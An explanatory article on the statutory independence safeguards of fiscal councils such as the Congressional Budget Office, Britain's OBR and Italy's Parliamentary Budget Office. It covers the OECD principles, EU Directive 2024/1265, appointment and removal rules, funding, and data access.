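# Statutory independence safeguards of the Congressional Budget Office, the Office for Budget Responsibility and other fiscal councils

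## What fiscal councils do and how they can be put under pressure

A fiscal council is a publicly funded, non-partisan body that analyses public finances independently of the finance ministry. Two of the best known are the Congressional Budget Office, which serves the United States Congress, and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the government's budget. Fiscal councils publish estimates of how fast the economy will grow, what a bill will cost and how much the state will owe decades from now, but they do not set taxes or spending. They need legal protection because their estimates can embarrass governments, which often appoint the people who make the estimates and fund their offices.

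The term "fiscal council" includes parliamentary budget offices. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, prefers "independent fiscal institution". Its *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) describes these bodies as under the statutory authority of either the executive or the legislature. They make their estimates before the state spends the money, whereas an audit office checks the accounts afterwards. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists councils inside parliaments (Canada, Italy, the United States), inside audit offices (France, Finland), attached to the executive (Belgium, Croatia) and outside government (Chile). The smallest councils have three staff and the largest more than 200.

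### The four usual tasks

A council's first task is forecasting. It prepares its own forecast of growth, revenue, spending and the deficit, or checks the finance ministry's. Checking is much more common. Of the 54 councils that Alonso and colleagues cover, 81% assess forecasts and 31% prepare them. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a paper from the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, finds that only three councils in the OECD produce the official forecast: the OBR, Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau and the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis.

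About 39% of councils cost proposed tax and spending measures, estimating how much each will cost or raise. This estimate, called the measure's score, is usually made against a baseline, which is a projection of the budget if policies stay as they are. Costing needs more detailed data than most of the councils' other tasks. A handful of councils, including the Dutch bureau, also cost political parties' election platforms.

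About 78% of councils also have the job of judging whether the government is keeping its fiscal rules. A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a large budget total, such as a ceiling on the deficit or on debt as a share of GDP. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one.

The remaining task is to analyse long-term debt. The council projects what today's policies imply for debt over decades, including slow-building pressures such as pensions and health care for an ageing population. In the IMF data, 63% of councils do this, and the OECD's *Independent fiscal institutions* gives a similar share for OECD members, 25 of 35 institutions.

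### Why they spread after 2008

Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States had fiscal councils long before the financial crisis. In the mid-1990s some economists began to discuss whether what had worked for independent central banks could also work for budgets. A parliament can delegate interest rates to a central bank and budget calculations to a fiscal council, but, as Curtice and colleagues point out, it cannot delegate decisions on taxes and spending without losing democratic accountability.

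The global financial crisis prompted many countries to create fiscal councils. Many had gone through severe recessions, seen their deficits widen and lost creditworthiness, and then had to cut spending or raise taxes at a bad point in the business cycle. According to the OECD's *Creating champions of fiscal sustainability*, one lesson governments drew was that somebody independent should monitor and report the risks in public finances. Scherie Nicol, who follows fiscal councils at the OECD, dates the peak in their creation to about 2012 to 2014. She called them "the offspring of the global financial crisis" in an interview with ECO News, *OECD recommends shielding appointments to the Public Finance Council from "political influence"*.

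The OECD's *Parliamentary budget offices and independent fiscal institutions* reports that 29 of the organisation's 38 members (76%) have at least one fiscal council. Six of the 29 have two, for a total of 35 national institutions. The underlying survey dates from December 2021 and leaves out Colombia and Costa Rica. *新たな役割への進化が求められている独立財政機関* (篠原, 2026) adds those two from IMF data, bringing the number of members with a council to 31. The seven without one are Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland, Switzerland and Türkiye. Worldwide, the number of councils more than doubled between 2010 and 2024, and most of the growth over the past decade came from emerging economies.

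### Why an estimate is worth pressing on

Governments are tempted to tax less or spend more than the country can sustain, because voters notice the benefits before they notice the debt. Fiscal rules make doing so more politically damaging. But most rules apply to the deficit or debt some years from now, so compliance has to be judged using a forecast. Curtice and colleagues recall that when the British Treasury produced its own forecasts, critics suspected it of starting from the result it wanted and adjusting the spending and tax projections to fit.

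Whether a bill complies with a fiscal rule can depend on whose cost estimate is used. In a hypothetical country, GDP is constant at 1,000 billion crowns and the deficit in three years' time may not exceed 3% of GDP, or 30 billion. The fiscal council forecasts a deficit of 26 billion under current policies. The government then introduces a bill to cut income tax. Its finance ministry estimates the cost at 3 billion a year, assuming that people will work more and that the tax on their extra earnings will recover some of the lost revenue. The council expects a weaker response and estimates the cost at 6 billion. The deficit would be 29 billion on the ministry's estimate, which meets the rule, but 32 billion, or 3.2% of GDP, on the council's. Under the council's estimate, the government must find 2 billion in savings, shrink the tax cut or admit that it is breaking its own rule.

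The two scores of the bill differ only in a judgement about how taxpayers behave. Competent economists can disagree about that judgement, which is why it is tempting for the government to press the council to change it. Getting the score down from 6 billion to 4 billion would be far easier than cutting spending by 2 billion. The government could also press for a higher revenue forecast. If the council raised its projection of tax revenue by 3 billion, the starting deficit would fall to 23 billion and the bill would pass even with a score of 6 billion.

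Councils can seldom stop a bill. Some countries require the government to explain publicly why it has departed from the council's forecast, but otherwise councils rely on persuasion. Governments can and do ignore both the councils and their own fiscal rules. Between 2009 and 2019, about 60% of advanced economies were in breach of their debt rules, by Alonso and colleagues' measure. A council's influence therefore depends on whether people believe its numbers.

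That belief is also valuable to the government. Curtice and colleagues cite research finding that effective fiscal rules monitored by a council lower government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average, which they calculate is worth £37–55 billion a year to Britain. The estimate is rough because it applies the average saving to all British debt. Nicol is more careful about cause and effect, and notes that countries hit hard by past crises tend to have built stronger institutions. Still, if even part of the effect is real, a government benefits over the years from a council it cannot influence, even though it has a reason in any particular year to put pressure on the council.

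### Ways to press a council, and the safeguard against each

The table lists the main kinds of pressure and the protection lawmakers use against each. Most of these protections appear in the OECD's 2014 principles.

| Pressure | Matching safeguard |
|---|---|
| Choosing a loyal or timid head | Selection on merit, with the qualifications written down, and a consent veto: a second body's power to block the appointment |
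| Dismissing the head after an unwelcome estimate | Removal for cause, meaning dismissal only on grounds listed in law, such as incapacity or misconduct (the opposite is removal at will: dismissal for any reason or none) |
| Refusing to reappoint the head, or leaving the post empty | A fixed term that outlasts the electoral cycle, a legal limit on the number of terms, and a holdover rule, which lets the head stay until a successor arrives |
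| Cutting the budget or capping the staff | A protected budget, for instance one that parliament sets, or one set for several years |
| Withholding or delaying data | An access right: a legal power to obtain the information needed for an estimate, with any exceptions spelled out |
| Narrowing the mandate | A mandate in higher-level legislation, with the freedom to start studies on the council's own initiative |
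| Blocking or delaying publication | A duty to publish everything, in the council's own name, with release dates fixed in advance |

Fiscal councils are vulnerable to political pressure when their leadership changes. Nicol made this point about Portugal, whose council was about to get new leaders, and urged "robust procedures" to keep politics out of the choice. Giving a second body a veto over appointments helps only if that body is not controlled by whoever makes them, and in a parliamentary system the government's majority may well control the committee that holds the veto. The power to reappoint members can also put pressure on them, less visibly than the power to dismiss them. Members typically serve terms of four to nine years, and most councils allow a further term, so a member who wants one has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it. A single non-renewable term would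 remove that reason, but councils would lose experienced people.

Limits on money and staff can gradually weaken a fiscal council by leaving it unable to produce some estimates. Slovenia's original Fiscal Rule Act allowed its council no more than four expert employees, which limited the depth of its analysis regardless of its mandate. A revised act removed the cap in April 2025. Other councils are vulnerable in yearly budget negotiations. Curtice and colleagues count five OECD councils, including the OBR, that negotiate their funding as government departments do and face cuts on the same terms.

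Access to data may matter even more than secure tenure for the council's head or a generous budget, since a council cannot score a tax bill without the tax records. Because the ministry will nearly always know more than the council, the OECD recommends that legislation guarantee access, backed where necessary by written agreements between the council and the ministries that hold the information. A right only to "relevant information" leaves room for a ministry to answer late, and during a budget week a late answer can be useless.

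A fiscal council's mandate can also limit its work without anyone breaking a rule or making a threat. France's Haut Conseil des Finances Publiques must concentrate on official forecasts and compliance with fiscal rules, typically over a horizon of about four years. In *From fiscal watchdogs to fiscal advocates*, a paper for the OECD, Casey (2024) judges this far too short to assess whether a pension system is sustainable. The council also has little freedom to choose its own work within those bounds. Rules on publication can leave a similar gap. The OBR must publish at least two forecasts a year, but the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, decides when, and in September 2022 the government announced a "mini-budget" of major measures without an OBR forecast.

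Audit offices face these problems too. *Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence*, an article about them, distinguishes direct interference with audits and reports from indirect interference through documents, budgets and administration, which leaves the formal mandate unchanged. Indirect interference is harder to resist because it is harder to recognise. Opposition parties and newspapers can object when a council's head is publicly dismissed, but a dataset that arrives three weeks late looks like, and sometimes is, an ordinary bureaucratic delay.

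### Legal independence and independence in practice

A fiscal council's legal independence consists of the protections in statutes and formal rules, while its independence in practice is its freedom to reach and publish unwelcome findings. Most of the available data concern legal independence. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Council Dataset*, the manual to the IMF's figures, warn that the dataset records legal arrangements, not how closely they are followed, and that operational independence varies significantly between councils. The companion paper finds that councils typically have the standard legal protections, but that it is often difficult to tell whether these hold in practice.

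The OECD's index has a similar limit. *Methodology for the Fiscal Advocacy Index* bases the independence score on whether leadership and operations are free from outside interference and whether funding is multi-year, preferably approved directly by the legislature. The average council scores 0.6 out of 1 and the OBR scores 0.77, but ministers could still announce the 2022 mini-budget without an OBR forecast because the law gave them discretion over timing. The OBR's high score for its rules as a whole was therefore a poor guide to the strength of the rule on timing.

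A council with weak legal protection may still publish freely for years because attacking it would hurt the government more than the estimate does. Casey interprets the British episode partly this way, arguing that the threat to the OBR ended up confirming its importance. But that is one case, in a country with a lively press and a well-known council, and it would be rash to expect the same for an obscure council of five people. Casey accepts that governments might retaliate against councils that speak out, and urges councils to speak out anyway because those that stay quiet risk becoming irrelevant.

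Self-censorship is the hardest effect of political pressure to observe. If a council lowers a cost estimate from 6 billion to 5 billion because its own budget is up for negotiation next month, no minister has interfered, no rule has been broken, and the published figure is still plausible. Outsiders can see dismissals and budget cuts, but mostly not the estimates that a council softened to avoid them. An absence of dismissals and cuts can therefore mean either that the safeguards work or that the council is censoring itself.

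An AI risk scoring office is a proposed public body that would check or re-estimate the probability of catastrophic harm that companies developing the most capable AI models report for their systems. It would face the same pressures from governments as fiscal councils do. It would also face them from the developers, which would hold much of the data it needed and could lose a great deal of money over a bad score.

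## The OECD Principles and the European Union's minimum standards

Two sets of international standards describe how the law should protect a fiscal council. One is a non-binding Recommendation that the OECD's governing body adopted on 13 February 2014. The other is European Union law, which binds the member states and became considerably more demanding in 2024.

### The OECD's 22 principles

Under the Recommendation, members that have a fiscal council or are considering one should "take into account" the 22 principles in its annex. The OECD does not recommend that every country create a council, and it leaves each country to choose its council's tasks. Heads and deputy heads of existing councils took part in the two years of discussion that led to the text, so the principles partly reflect what those officials thought they needed.

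The principles come under nine headings: local ownership (two principles), independence and non-partisanship (six), mandate (three), resources (one), relationship with the legislature (two), access to information (two), transparency (four), communications (one) and external evaluation (one).

The OECD recommends choosing a council's leaders without regard to party. The written qualifications should include proven competence in economics and public finance and familiarity with the budget process. Ireland, Portugal and Sweden also allow foreigners to serve, which gives them more qualified candidates and reduces the risk of groupthink. The OECD lists a role for parliament's budget committee in appointments and dismissals as only one of several ways to make a council accountable to parliament, so a country can follow the principles without giving anyone a veto over these decisions.

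Under the OECD Principles, legislation should specify the length and number of leaders' terms, and the criteria and procedure for dismissing them for cause. A term that outlasts the electoral cycle makes a leader less dependent on any one parliament. For example, a leader who starts a six-year term halfway through a four-year parliament also serves throughout the next one, whose members had no part in the choice. However, the OECD does not list acceptable grounds for dismissal or specify who should decide whether a case meets them. A law that let the finance minister dismiss the leader for "unsatisfactory performance" would arguably fit the wording but give little protection. The principles also do not cover what should happen when a term ends before a successor has been chosen.

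Under the OECD Principles, a council's resources should match its mandate, and governments should publish its funding and treat it like that of other independent bodies, such as audit offices. The OECD is more tentative about multi-year funding commitments, which it says "may" further protect a council from political pressure.

The OECD's wording on data is stronger. The OECD recommends that councils have a right to timely access to all relevant information, including the methods and assumptions behind the budget. Any restrictions, for instance to protect taxpayers' privacy or national defence, should also be set out in legislation. The OECD suggests security clearance for council staff as one safeguard, so that they can work with sensitive material.

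Councils' published reports should be free and fully explain the data and methods. The OECD accepts some confidentiality while legislators are still drafting a bill. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, gives legislators early estimates and keeps them confidential until the proposal becomes public. Outside experts should evaluate the council's work. They could review selected studies, assess the quality of the council's analysis every year or sit on a permanent advisory panel. A foreign council could also carry out a peer review.

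In 2022 the OECD reported, drawing mainly on a 2021 survey, that countries were applying the principles widely. Several had changed their rules to fit the principles more closely, with particular progress on access to information and external evaluation. But the OECD had too little evidence to assess how well councils communicate or what resources a given mandate requires. Without a measure of sufficient resources, a council will find it hard to prove that a government has underfunded it. The next report is due in 2027.

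### A bill in Northern Ireland

In September 2025 the OECD compared a bill that would put Northern Ireland's fiscal council on a statutory footing with the principles. In its submission to the Northern Ireland Assembly's finance committee, *Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill*, the OECD found the bill well aligned with 10 principles, partially aligned with four and poorly aligned with seven. The remaining principle, on broad national ownership, did not apply to the text of a bill. The OECD praised the council's clear functions, freedom to plan its own work, legal right to government information and duty to publish. The table lists the 11 shortfalls.

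| Subject | Gap in the bill | The OECD's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of leaders | The Department of Finance appoints members, with no criteria of merit | Put qualifications in the law; many councils also have a second approval, for example by parliament's budget committee |
| Terms | No staggering of appointments | Stagger them, and appoint successors before terms end |
| Leaders' other interests | No detailed conflict-of-interest rules, and nothing on whether posts are full-time | Add rules on both |
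| Staff contracts | The Department must approve the terms of employment | Give the council full autonomy over staffing |
| Staff selection | No hiring requirements | Specify qualifications and transparent recruitment |
| Link to the budget | A report for each financial year | A report for each fiscal event, such as a budget |
| Funding | The council's costs sit within the Department's estimates | Create a separate budget line |
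| Requests from the Assembly | No procedure for answering committees or members | Create one |
| Limits on access to information | Legal limits without detailed safeguards | Add a way to escalate disputes |
| Communication | Nothing on the media or the public | Add provisions |
| External review | Periodic reviews with no stated source of funding | Clarify how to fund them |

The count of principles gives each one equal weight, so it does not show how much power the bill concentrates in the Department of Finance. The department would choose the council's members, approve its staff's terms of employment and hold its money. The council's right to information would also be weaker than it looks, because the bill has no procedure for escalating refused requests.

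### Italy's office after ten years

Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office (UPB in Italian) had been operating for a decade when its board asked for an external review in May 2025. The OECD published the review, by Casey, Nicol and colleagues, in 2026. The co-authors included Yves Giroux, a former head of Canada's parliamentary budget office, and an economist from Spain's fiscal council.

Italian law protects the office's money unusually well. Each chamber of parliament pays half of a permanent yearly sum, which by law cannot be cancelled and must be adequate for the office's mandate. Parliament also cannot alter the contents of the office's budget. The law protects the sum against cuts in cash terms but does not raise it automatically with pay and prices, so inflation has reduced what it can buy. As the OECD shows in *The work of the UPB*, the sum stayed at €6 million a year from 2014 to 2024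 and rose to €7 million only in 2025.

The office can hire and dismiss its own staff, within a legal cap of 40, and currently employs 32. Other public bodies, including the finance ministry and the Bank of Italy, must lend it staff on request. These secondments let the office recruit senior experts quickly, but the OECD, concerned about continuity, concludes that it now relies on them too heavily and should hire more permanent staff. Secondments may also put independence at risk, since an analyst who expects to return to the finance ministry has a reason not to embarrass it.

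The terms of all three members of the office's governing council end at the same time. The OECD recommends staggering the terms to avoid uncertainty and preserve continuity. Staggering would also make it harder for one parliamentary majority to replace the whole leadership at once.

### What EU law requires

Directive 2011/85/EU, in force since December 2011, called for independent bodies to monitor whether governments kept their national fiscal rules. Member states must write a directive's requirements into their own law, a step called transposition, whereas a regulation applies directly. Regulation 473/2013, which covers only the euro area, requires an independent body to produce or endorse the economic forecasts behind the budget. Under the regulation's definition, such a body must, among other things, have members nominated for their experience and competence, adequate resources and appropriate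 access to information.

The "comply or explain" principle requires a government to follow a council's assessment or explain why it will not. It came from common principles linked to the Fiscal Compact, a 2012 treaty. In most member states, it has applied mainly when a government has broken a fiscal rule and has to correct course.

*EU fiscal governance*, a summary of a report by the European Court of Auditors, describes the EU's requirements as softer than international standards in several respects. The auditors also found that the European Commission, the EU's executive, knew little about whether countries applied the EU's requirements properly. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, cited the auditors' 2019 report when it amended the 2011 directive in April 2024 through Directive 2024/1265.

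The new Article 8a covers every member state, including those outside the euro area. It requires fiscal councils to have a basis in law and meet the standards in the table, according to *Examining different models of IFIs*, a presentation by a Commission official (Grevesmühl, 2026). The comply-or-explain principle now applies more widely to their assessments, and a government that disagrees should explain its position within two months, according to European Newsroom. Member states had until 31 December 2025 to transpose the directive.

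The right-hand column gives the position in mid-October 2025, as reported in the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (December 2025).

| Requirement in Article 8a | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Appointment on merit through transparent procedures | Almost all councils have rules on qualifications, but finance ministries often have a strong influence on nominations |
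| No instructions from anyone | About half have an explicit ban; another third have a general reference to independence |
| Capacity to communicate publicly | A formal right to communicate freely everywhere except France |
| Adequate and stable resources | Very few countries protect funding by law |
| Adequate and timely access to information | About three quarters have a legal right, but problems with budget data persist |
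| Regular external evaluation | About two thirds have never had one |
| Comply or explain | Mostly limited to breaches of fiscal rules |

Grevesmühl's list of requirements does not include the length of terms or the grounds for dismissal, both of which the OECD wants set out in legislation. The binding EU rules therefore cover less than the voluntary OECD principles on the most direct way to put pressure on a council's head. The ban on taking instructions may help indirectly, because a government would struggle to justify dismissing someone for refusing an instruction it had no right to give.

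Most of these councils are very small, with a median budget of about €900,000 a year and a median staff of 6.5 people. Budgets range from €100,000 at one of Luxembourg's two councils to around €11 million in Spain. Some councils cannot spend all they receive because civil service pay scales make it hard to fill their posts. The Commission gives only three examples of legal protection for funding. Malta links its council's funding to inflation, which would have solved the Italian office's problem. Latvia requires enough money for a certain number of activities, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances, which the government must justify.

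The Commission also describes several ways to reduce the finance ministry's influence over appointments. In Portugal and Greece, the central bank's governor and the head of the state audit court take part in nominations. In Ireland, a selection committee that includes the council's current chair and an outsider draws up a shortlist after an open competition. In Italy, the budget committees of both chambers choose ten candidates by a two-thirds majority, which usually requires some opposition votes.

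### How far governments have complied

The European Commission's *Interim Progress Report on the implementation of Council Directive 2024/1265/EU* (2025), published in July 2025, presents governments' own accounts of their progress. A third of member states thought their laws already covered most of the independence safeguards, while more than a third thought they still had to act. Very few had the necessary legislation on external evaluation. Grevesmühl's *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* (2025), published the same month, used information up to May 2024 and found that almost every member state needed to act on some provisions.

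Some of the delays were tied to elections. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) records that Belgium blamed the time it took to form a government after its 2024 elections, and that Czechia planned to legislate after an election due in late 2025. In Bulgaria, a working group inside the finance ministry was to discuss any further changes to the fiscal council's law, which gave the ministry a role in designing safeguards meant to protect the council from it.

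By early February 2026 the Commission had opened infringement procedures against 15 member states for failing to transpose the directive fully, as the Bulgarian news agency BTA reported in *EC Opens Infringement Procedure against Bulgaria over Incomplete Transposition of EU Requirements*. The list is a poor guide to how independent the countries' councils are, because the directive also covers budget statistics and climate-related risks, and a government may be listed only for being late on those. Malta, Latvia and Portugal, the Commission's three examples of legal protection for funding, are all on the list. Neither of the Commission's 2025 reports assesses whether national laws conform to the directive, a check that began only after the deadline.

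Councils are less satisfied than governments with the new safeguards. The EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) surveyed them between 16 December 2025 and 23 January 2026. Eleven were satisfied with progress on transposition, 12 reported some but insufficient progress and two reported none. Four had not been involved in transposition. Councils have an interest in stronger protection, but they are also the first to notice late data or a shortage of funds.

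### Paper compliance and external reviews

A common objection to standards of this kind is that they reward compliance on paper. A government could pass a model law and then answer data requests late, or choose a loyal candidate who meets every formal requirement. The Commission itself reports that a formal right to information "by no means guarantees" timely and complete access. A checklist of legal provisions would also give the Danish and Dutch governments no credit for responding to their long-standing councils, which they traditionally do without any legal duty.

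External reviews are a partial answer, because they examine how a council works as well as what its law contains. In Italy, the reviewers consulted people who deal with the office and judged its access to data broadly good. They also found a shortage of mid-level analysts, which could not have been learned from the statute. The OECD's Northern Ireland assessment could not have produced such findings because it covered only the text of a bill.

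But reviews are still too rare to do much to protect councils' independence. The OECD lists ten in-depth reviews between 2017 and 2021, two of them of councils below national level. Even in Ireland and Lithuania, where evaluations are well established, they take place only every four to six years, so a government could do a lot of damage between them. The Italian office asked for its own review, and councils that volunteer may well be those with the least to fear. Article 8a should reduce that problem by making evaluations compulsory, provided governments do not choose lenient evaluators.

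Good practice also lasts only if successive governments choose to continue it. The Commission notes that older councils tend to rely on established practice and unwritten rules, and it wants member states to put these into law for greater protection. A Danish or Dutch government that stopped responding to its council would then break the law as well as custom.

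## The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) would fall short of several of the OECD Principles. Either chamber of Congress can dismiss its director for any reason, and Congress sets its budget each year. Yet no director has been dismissed since the office opened on 24 February 1975. The CBO's main duty is to supply the Budget Committees of the House of Representatives and the Senate with information on bills, spending and revenue, and by custom it does not recommend policies.

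### Appointment and term

Most of the rules on the office's leadership, staff and data are in one section of federal law, 2 U.S.C. 601 (*Establishment*), which dates from the Congressional Budget Act of 1974.

The Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the director. They must consider recommendations from the two Budget Committees but need not follow them. The US president has no part in the choice, and neither chamber votes on it. In effect, each of the two officers can veto the other's choice. The Speaker leads the House majority, and the President pro tempore is by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party, so this veto stops a partisan appointment only when different parties control the two chambers.

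The law requires the Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate to choose the director "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of his fitness". It lists no qualifications, such as training in economics, and assigns no one to check a candidate's fitness. Previous work for one party does not disqualify a candidate. Before becoming directors, Rudolph Penner had been chief economist at President Ford's budget office, and Dan Crippen had advised President Reagan on domestic policy.

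The Director's term lasts four years and expires on 3 January of the year before a presidential election. Before 1997, the law set the first expiry at noon on 3 January 1979 and later ones at four-year intervals. The 1997 amendment explicitly stated the four-year length and tied the expiry to presidential elections. It did not lengthen anyone's term, because both versions produce the same dates, including 3 January 2027.

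The director's term always ends on 3 January after the midterm elections, the same day a new Congress begins. A party that wins both chambers at the midterms can therefore pick a new director almost at once, while a party that wins them in a presidential election year inherits a director with two years left to serve.

In 1974 Congress rejected an alternative that would have given the director a six-year term and required both chambers to approve the appointment. A six-year term would have covered three Congresses instead of two, and terms would have expired alternately after midterm and presidential elections. The approval requirement would have put every candidate through public votes and given each chamber another opportunity to leave the post empty. Vacancies have been a problem even without such votes.

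A holdover rule, which lets a director stay on until a successor arrives, covers some of these gaps. It protects the office better than it protects the director, whom the two officers can replace at any time during a holdover by agreeing on someone else. A late appointment does not extend the term, because anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the remainder. The Congressional Budget Office's *Organization and Staffing* dates the second appointment of Phillip Swagel, the current director, to 27 July 2023. He had been held over for almost seven months by then, so his second four-year term will last less than three and a half years.

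Congress controls only the post of director. The director alone appoints the deputy director and can dismiss the deputy at any time. The deputy takes over whenever the director is absent or incapacitated, or the post is vacant. The director also hires all other staff, without regard to party, and sets their pay.

### Removal by either chamber

The removal clause reads in full: "The Director may be removed by either House by resolution." It requires no cause, hearing or notice. In the House, 218 votes would be enough if every seat were filled and every member voted. Removal at will by one chamber is easier than appointment, which requires officers from both chambers to agree.

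A chamber that removes the director by itself still cannot choose the successor by itself. If the House removed the director, the deputy whom that director had chosen would become acting director, and the section does not expressly allow either chamber to remove the deputy. To appoint a director it preferred, the House majority would need the agreement of the Senate's President pro tempore.

The best record of how directors have left is the Congressional Research Service's report *Congressional Budget Office*, last updated in October 2019, which describes the tenure of every director up to then. Two resigned before their terms ended, and the other seven former directors left at or after the end of a term. The report mentions no removals, though it does not state outright that Congress has never used its power to remove a director. Only Swagel has held the post since, and he was still director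 in November 2026.

GovInfo's *Congressional Budget Office*, an index to the official record of Congress, lists at least one attempt to remove Swagel, a House resolution of 15 January 2026 (H. Res. 1006). The House did not remove him. Another entry for the same day is a bill apparently meant to rename the office the "China Budget Office", which suggests that some of this activity was closer to protest than to lawmaking.

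### How directors were chosen and how they left

According to the Congressional Research Service, which relies on press reports for this account, the House and Senate Budget Committees take turns recommending a candidate for director, and the Speaker and President pro tempore have accepted their recommendations. Pete Domenici, chairman of the Senate committee, recommended Crippen in 1999, and Jim Nussle, chairman of the House committee, recommended Douglas Holtz-Eakin in 2003. No statute requires either practice, and the Service warns that the chambers may disagree about how the custom applies in future.

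The table combines the Service's dates with the party that controlled each chamber when the director first took the job. D stands for Democratic and R for Republican.

| Director | In office | House / Senate at first appointment | How the tenure ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Rivlin | 1975–1983 | D / D | Served two terms, then held over for nearly eight months |
| Rudolph Penner | 1983–1987 | D / R | Held over for about four months, then left with no successor in place |
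| Robert Reischauer | 1989–1995 | D / D | Reappointed in 1991; replaced after his second term |
| June O'Neill | 1995–1999 | R / R | Did not seek a second term |
| Dan Crippen | 1999–2003 | R / R | Left on the day his term expired |
| Douglas Holtz-Eakin | 2003–2005 | R / R | Resigned about a year early |
| Peter Orszag | 2007–2008 | D / D | Resigned about two years early |
| Douglas Elmendorf | 2009–2015 | D / D | Finished Orszag's term, won reappointment in 2011; replaced after that term |
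| Keith Hall | 2015–2019 | R / R | Replaced after one term |
| Phillip Swagel | 2019– | D / R | Reappointed in 2023; retiring in January 2027 |

Only four of the ten directors have won a further term: Rivlin, Reischauer, Elmendorf and Swagel. It is harder to tell who wanted one and did not get it, but Hall is the clearest case. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported in *Sources* (2019) that he was said to be interested in staying but that Michael Enzi, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, "opted to go in a different direction". Republicans had controlled both chambers when Hall was appointed, so the party that chose him also declined to keep him. O'Neill's departure is more ambiguous. A 1998 Congress Daily headline, cited by the Congressional Research Service, described her as forgoing a second term "amid criticism".

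Neither case required a vote or a stated reason, so the lack of removals is a poor guide to how secure directors have been. The law does not limit the number of terms, so any director seeking another may face pressure from the committees whose bills the office scores.

Vacancies have been another weakness. After Penner left in April 1987, two acting directors ran the office in succession until March 1989, nearly half of a four-year term. Acting directors also served for just over a year after Holtz-Eakin resigned and for about two months after Orszag did. An acting director has the same duties as a permanent one, but the Speaker and President pro tempore can end an acting director's tenure whenever they agree on an appointment.

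### Money and staff

The law authorises "such sums as may be necessary" for the office, which permits Congress to fund it but does not commit Congress to any amount. The office must request its funding every year, and Congress grants it in the legislative branch appropriation. No multi-year commitment or minimum amount protects its budget.

In April 2025 Swagel asked a Senate subcommittee for $75.8 million for fiscal year 2026, $5.8 million more than the office's 2025 funding of about $70 million (*The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). A year later he asked for $76.3 million for 2027, $1.5 million more than the office was receiving (*The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Congress had therefore provided about $74.8 million for 2026, $1 million less than he had requested but roughly 7%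 more than in 2025.

The Congressional Budget Office has no legally protected budget but has recently had a large increase, while inflation reduced the value of the legally protected sum given to Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office. Legal protection guards against a sudden cut but does not indicate how well funded an office will be.

A sudden budget cut would hurt the CBO quickly. Pay and benefits account for 85% of its 2027 request and information technology for 11.7%, which leaves about $2.5 million for everything else, including training, outside experts and supplies. A 5% cut, about $3.8 million, would exceed that remainder, so the director would have to cut analysts' jobs or computing power. The office would then produce fewer cost estimates or take longer to produce them.

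The law also gives Congress some smaller controls over the office's resources. The director needs approval from a committee in each chamber to equip the office with up-to-date computers. The office must also send staff on temporary assignment when either Budget Committee asks for them. This arrangement lends the fiscal council's analysts to the politicians it serves, the reverse of Italy's secondments, but it carries a similar risk to independence.

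### Access to data

The strongest part of the office's statute is the right to obtain information, which Congress strengthened in 2024. Federal departments and regulatory agencies must give the office any available material that the director "determines to be necessary".

Until 2024, the office's right to information from agencies had a large exception. Under the older wording, in the U.S. Code's *Establishment* (2023), agencies did not have to provide material whose disclosure would violate the law. For example, if the office wanted individual patients' records to score a change to a health programme, an agency could lawfully refuse if a privacy statute forbade it to disclose them.

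The Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act, which took effect on 30 September 2024, deleted the exception. Agencies must now supply the material with or without a written agreement, provided that the director keeps it as confidential as the agencies must by law. A law passed after that date can limit the director's access only if it refers specifically to the paragraph it overrides, so a broadly worded privacy bill cannot do so by accident.

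That protection does not extend to statutes already in force in September 2024, so an agency might still argue that an older and more specific secrecy law prevails over the general duty to share. The section also sets no deadline or penalty and provides no way to challenge a refusal in court. The director's practical remedy is to complain to the committees, which control the agencies' budgets. The right does not oblige anyone outside government, including private companies, to give the office anything.

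### Tax estimates and the committees' last word

The Joint Committee on Taxation, a committee of senators and representatives with its own staff of economists and lawyers, estimates the revenue effects of most tax bills. The office must "use exclusively" the committee's figures for income, estate, gift, excise and payroll taxes.

If the Joint Committee's staff estimate that a bill's income tax cut will lose $90 billion, and the CBO estimates that its expansion of food aid will cost $30 billion, the published total is $120 billion. The total would be the same even if the CBO's own economists believed that the tax cut would lose $100 billion. A politician who wants a lower cost estimate for a tax cut therefore has little to gain from pressuring the CBO's director. The politician will instead pressure the Joint Committee's staff, whom section 601 does not protect.

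Another sentence in the same subsection limits how much any score can bind Congress. Members can raise a point of order, a formal objection that a bill breaks the budget rules, and the outcome may depend on the bill's cost. The Budget Committees "shall determine all estimates" for that purpose. In practice they usually need the CBO's figures, but the law lets them decide which figures count. A majority that dislikes a score can therefore set it aside without dismissing the director, cutting the office's budget or asking its staff to change a number. This weakens the score's legal force but probably makes the director's job more secure, because the majority has less reason to attack the person who produced the score.

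### The succession of 2026–27

Swagel announced in mid-November 2026, shortly after midterm elections gave the Democrats both chambers, that he would retire in January, when his term ends. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on congressional spending, reported the news on 20 November. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* describes Republicans hurrying nominations through the Senate before they lose control, including one for Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office. The CBO directorship differs because its term expires on the day the new Congress begins.

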